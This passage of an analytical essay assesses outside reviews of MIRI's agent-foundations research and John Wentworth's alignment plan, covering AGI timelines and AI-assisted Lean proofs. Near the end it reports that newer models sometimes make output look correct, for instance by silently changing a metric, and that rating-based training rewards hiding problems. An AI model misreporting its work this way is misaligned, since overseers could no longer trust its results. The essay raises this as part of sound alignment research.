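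After MIRI closed its agent foundations team, Abram Demski, a former employee who co-wrote one of the papers reviewed in 2016, said his impression was that losing outside feedback had slowed the work significantly. This is some evidence against the view that outsiders had little to offer, but it comes from only one former employee and concerns the pace of the research, not its quality.

### Missing background or a private standard

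MIRI's defenders can argue that the reviewers lacked the background to see what the papers were worth. One reviewer overlooked the coin example, and a second, external reviewer criticised MIRI's taste in problems after looking "not very carefully" at two or three other papers. Logical induction is stronger evidence for the defenders' argument, because MIRI valued the clash between the two methods before that clash had led to a published theorem.

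But one of the advisers had also noticed the clash, and wrote in a review of the paper on coherent probabilities that MIRI's difficulty in reconciling its two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting than the paper itself. The adviser was not very optimistic, but could imagine becoming more excited if it led to further results. So an outsider could find the promising part from the papers and a blog post. Outsiders could also recognise good work that MIRI expected them to miss. Soares had thought most external reviewers would not understand Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, but its only external reviewer understood and admired it.

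Dewey pointed out in 2017 that the reviewers had generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, which he would not have expected if poor communication explained most of their opinions. He also gave a counterexample to his own reasoning. He believed MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory, but few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication.

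Soares publicly accepted part of the blame. Midway through the review, Dewey had written up his understanding of the agenda, and Soares said this revealed many misunderstandings he should have caught earlier. One sceptic still argued that MIRI could hardly have hoped for a fairer hearing, since some of those involved had worked with MIRI before. If 100 hours were not enough to convince Dewey, the sceptic said, MIRI had little chance with the rest of the field.

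The opposite explanation is that insiders graded themselves by a standard nobody else could apply. Yudkowsky's remarks about simple cores give this some support, because they give MIRI a reason to discount any reviewer who finds a result easy. But in 2016 MIRI also forecast the reviews numerically, allowed the foundation to publish most of them, and soon produced a theorem that an outside expert admired. The explanation is much stronger for the 2017 programme, for which MIRI offered outsiders no comparable evidence.

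Missing background probably explains part of the dispute over quality. It explains much less of the dispute over relevance, because most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical after logical induction, and their doubts were about what kind of AI people would build.

A funder could help separate the two explanations with an experiment that gives some reviewers only the papers, and others the papers and a week with the people who wrote them. If missing background is the problem, the second group should rate the work more highly. Since a week with enthusiastic people might raise anyone's opinion, the funder should repeat the test with work that specialists agree is weak. It could also test MIRI's standard by asking several insiders to independently grade a mixed set of unfamiliar results and predict which ones other researchers would build on. If the insiders disagreed, or nobody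 built on their favourites, outsiders would have little reason to trust the grades.

Outsiders can review research without making it public. In 2016 MIRI showed logical induction to Dewey and Christiano in confidence, and they reviewed it before anyone had written it up. A few trusted reviewers could examine the 2017 programme in the same way and publish only their conclusions about why it failed.

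## Whether the time left is the right measure of a theory

Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that MIRI's research would be useful if advanced AI came soon, and MIRI's leaders later gave up on the 2017 programme partly because it was too slow for the time they thought was left. John Wentworth doesn't judge his work by the time left. When he published *The Plan* in 2021, his median estimate was that AGI was ten to fifteen years away, but he wrote that he would not change strategy much until only 18 to 24 months remained.

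Wentworth thought people could "slap something together" in two years from whatever they understood by then, though he did not expect to solve alignment in that time. He expected the job to take less than a year and added the rest for delays, safety margins and some trial and error. Until then, he argued, working on basic confusions about agents would do far more good than working on anything else, even if nobody finished the theory.

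In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth imagines engineers in 1600 who want to build a mile-high tower as soon as possible. They would spend most of their time testing materials and learning how structures behave, and start on the tower only near the end. If someone moved the deadline to an earlier date, the engineers would build with whatever they had learned by then. Similarly, if Wentworth had found out in 2021 that AGI was two years away, he would have spent a few more months on his algorithms for extracting abstractions and then mostly applied them to interpretability.

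### The value of an unfinished theory

MIRI and Wentworth disagree mainly about what part of a theory is worth. Let $V(t)$ be the safety that people gain from $t$ years of research. If AGI is $T$ years away, the last year of research adds

$$V(T)-V(T-1)$$

Suppose a complete theory takes 40 years and AGI is 10 years away. If an unfinished theory is worthless, ten years of research produce no benefit. If the theory's value rises steadily, they produce a quarter of the full benefit. MIRI's reasoning is closer to the first case and Wentworth's to the second.

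MIRI's leaders expect the first major failure with a superintelligence to kill everyone, so a method that deals with most of the dangers might save nobody. Wentworth expects partial understanding to help before that point. He thinks it should give engineers better tools for looking inside neural networks and show them which questions to ask and which failures to look for, so that ordinary trial and error works better.

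His own record is some evidence on this question. In 2021 he expected his work on abstraction to provide very strong interpretability tools well before he had a full theory of agents. Almost five years later, none of his practical trials has produced a tool that other people use. An unfinished theory could still be useful, but his has not yet been useful in the way he predicted.

The theory would also do little good if no company used it, however much the theorists had learned. Wentworth and Lorell don't build frontier AI systems, so the last 18 to 24 months of the plan depend largely on people who do. In 2023 Wentworth wrote that, ideally, someone would always be working on a rushed version in case time ran out, but he didn't name anyone who was. A company in a race would have to adopt a half-finished theory and find staff who understood it.

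MIRI's measure has a different weakness because it depends on a deadline nobody knows. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be five or thirty years away, and the theory will take twenty years to finish. The average wait is 17.5 years, so the theory looks too late, but it has a 50% chance of being ready in time. If theorists can do nothing useful in the five-year case, they should plan for the thirty-year one.

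### Ten years or two to three

Wentworth called his 2021 estimate a gut feeling, based on how much the previous decade had surprised him. He added that another AI winter, a period in which interest and funding collapse, would not shock him.

By the end of 2024 he no longer had a single estimate. In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, he wrote that his timeline depended on whether reasoning models like OpenAI's new o1 and o3, perhaps built on the next generation of base model, would reach "criticality", the ability to improve themselves autonomously and in more than narrow ways. If they would, criticality was probably two to three years away. If not, AGI needed another advance as large as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and about ten years seemed reasonable. He thought the second case was more likely but was not very confident.

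Two to three years from Wentworth's post is the end of 2026 to the end of 2027. His threshold for changing strategy, 18 to 24 months earlier, falls between the day he published the post and the middle of 2026. If the fast case is right, he has already passed that threshold.

His rule doesn't cover forecasts with two peaks. If he gave the fast case 40 per cent and the slow case 60, his median would be about ten years, far from the threshold, despite a 40 per cent chance of having almost no time left. A rule based on probability would work better, such as starting the rushed version once the chance of AGI within two years passes 20 per cent.

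Wentworth has another reason for continuing with theory. He wrote that in the fast case, any good outcome probably requires handing much of alignment research to AI, and the main obstacle would be people's own limited understanding of how to align a much smarter system. He therefore recommends much the same work in both cases. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he and Lorell planned to keep working on foundations "until very late in the game". Timelines do, however, affect how he thinks the work is going, since his estimate that he and Lorell needed to be three to four times as productive makes sense only with some deadline in mind.

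As of early October 2026, no theorist appears to have announced that the threshold has been reached. Wentworth spent several months of 2026 mostly on interpretability experiments, which resembles what he had said he would do with two years left. But he did not present the experiments as a response to short timelines, and they also fit the second approach in his 2025 update, studying how networks represent the physical world.

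Some theorists see less reason to hurry. Thane Ruthenis, who works on agent foundations, wrote in *A Bear Case* (2025) that he expected none of the known ways of improving AI to be enough for AGI. That September, in a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he wrote that he was more confident than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He still put the probability at about 20 per cent for scenarios in which language models transform the world or kill everyone.

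### The AI winter that did not come

Wentworth also made a forecast in his 2024 post that readers can now check. He wrote that another AI winter was likely "in the next year or so" if the excitement about reasoning models was overblown.

There was no AI winter. Enthusiasm cooled for a while in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, but early in 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. The nonprofit's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists rapidly growing AI revenue as its first piece of evidence. It also recounts how the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later.

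This does not show that Wentworth's forecast was wrong, because he made it only for the case in which the excitement was overblown. It does mean that he should change his mind about something. Suppose he gave that case 60 per cent, gave a winter 70 per cent if it held, and expected no winter otherwise. After a year without one, the probability that the excitement was overblown should be

$$\frac{0.6\times 0.3}{0.6\times 0.3+0.4\times 1}\approx 0.31$$

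The numbers are illustrative, but any similar ones would also make the fast case more likely. Wentworth can avoid that conclusion by deciding that he was wrong to expect a winter in the slow case, and it seems more likely that he was. Companies will keep paying for useful AI whether or not it can improve itself, so a boom could happen even if AGI is ten years away. Readers can't score the conditional forecast until they know whether these models reach criticality, and the window he gave for that runs until the end of 2027. A reader of the 2025 update suggested a middle case, with about five years to go.

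### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasters still disagree widely. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 per cent, up from about 15. 80,000 Hours gives four reasons why AGI could still be a long way off. If full automation counts as criticality, Redwood Research's figure implies a nearly 30 per cent chance that Wentworth's 18-month mark will have passed by the middle of 2027.

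### Whether AI can speed up the theory

All these comparisons assume that theorists keep working at their present pace. AI systems that can do mathematics might change that pace, and they improved a great deal in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge that gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level problems with AI models. The mathematicians who set the problems knew the solutions but had not published them. OpenAI claimed to have solved six. Anthropic (2026), a competitor, praised the test but cautioned that it matters a lot how the problems were solved. A model that works alone has done something different from one whose users give it hints or pick out its best attempts.

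In *Vibe physics*, a guest post for Anthropic, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes supervising the company's model Claude through a theoretical calculation without touching a file himself. He reports that they produced a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, after more than 110 drafts. He had the expertise to check the work. The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) judged in August that this was the year language models began to help his understanding of mathematics more than they hurt it, but that the effect was still relatively small.

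Theorists working on natural latents have seen a similar change. Wentworth and Lorell, for example, had to withdraw a flawed proof about looser and stricter natural latents. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the post that announced it, reports that the problem had held them up for four months. They offered a bounty for a solution. Other researchers worked on the problem part-time without success, and guessed in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that an automated theorem prover might solve it "in the next year or two".

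Lorell solved the problem sooner than that, finding a new proof in the summer of 2026 after about two months of work. Language models wrote all of it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Wentworth called it "pretty gnarly" and said he had not looked at it but assumed it worked. After they published the result in August, a reader ran the Lean code and confirmed that it passed.

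An independent researcher also used language models and Lean to settle a second bounty problem, by finding a counterexample. Wentworth was about 80 per cent confident that both problems had been resolved. He wrote that language models had begun to speed up meaningful parts of his and Lorell's work in the previous four months or so, though he had found them of little help two years earlier.

The new proof also fills a gap in the theory. Researchers can look for the looser kind of latent in a dataset by searching for three variables, each of which accounts for everything the other two share. When they find one, they know from the theorem that a stricter latent also exists, with some loss of accuracy, so they know what to compute next.

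### What people still have to check

Wentworth argued in 2023 that people's own understanding limits how much alignment research they can hand to AI. He illustrated this with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. A better expert would not help much, because the client does not know what to ask for. In 2025 he said more directly that people have to be able to tell real progress from "slop", text that looks plausible but is worthless.

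Lean removes much of this difficulty for proofs. Wentworth could reasonably rely on a proof he had not read, because a computer had checked it. He described the models as trying a huge number of things until something works, and said that Lean makes this a workable way to find proofs. But Lean checks only that a theorem follows from its definitions, not whether the definition of a natural latent captures what people mean by a concept. Critics of the theory have mostly attacked it on that point.

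Without such a checker, the work can be slow and unpleasant. Mathematicians who used language models to strengthen a geometry paper got one essentially correct argument, but they also had to sort through dozens of pages of wrong arguments from many failed attempts. Experiments have a similar problem. Wentworth thinks he can usually tell from the graphs when a model's code is wrong. An interpretability researcher agreed but added that newer models are better at making an output look correct, for instance by changing a metric without saying so. Wentworth expected something like this in 2023, when he argued that training on human ratings rewards a system for hiding its problems.

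His claim is therefore too broad for proofs but still plausible for choosing definitions and research questions. In First Proof and both bounty problems, people posed the questions before any AI worked on them. Wentworth reported in 2026 that Claude could write the code for his experiments but that its interpretations of the results and suggestions for next steps were "still mostly useless". Redwood Research likewise expects the strongest near-term gains on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

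This limits how much faster the theory can go. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

In 2023 Wentworth wrote that he and Lorell spent the large majority of their time theorizing and talking through examples, and that coding a toy model took only days. If coding is a fifth of the work, making it instant would speed up the project by only 1.25 times. AI would have to take over at least two thirds of the work to make them three times as productive, and at least three quarters to make them four times as productive. Automated proofs increase the share that AI can do, but Wentworth has not said by how much.

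AI help could also change the threshold. Wentworth set it at 18 to 24 months because he thought people would need that long to turn partial understanding into a working system. He last repeated the figure in 2023, when models could do much less of the engineering. If AI now makes that final stage faster, he could keep working on the theory for longer. But if people have to check most of the result by hand, 18 to 24 months may still be too short.
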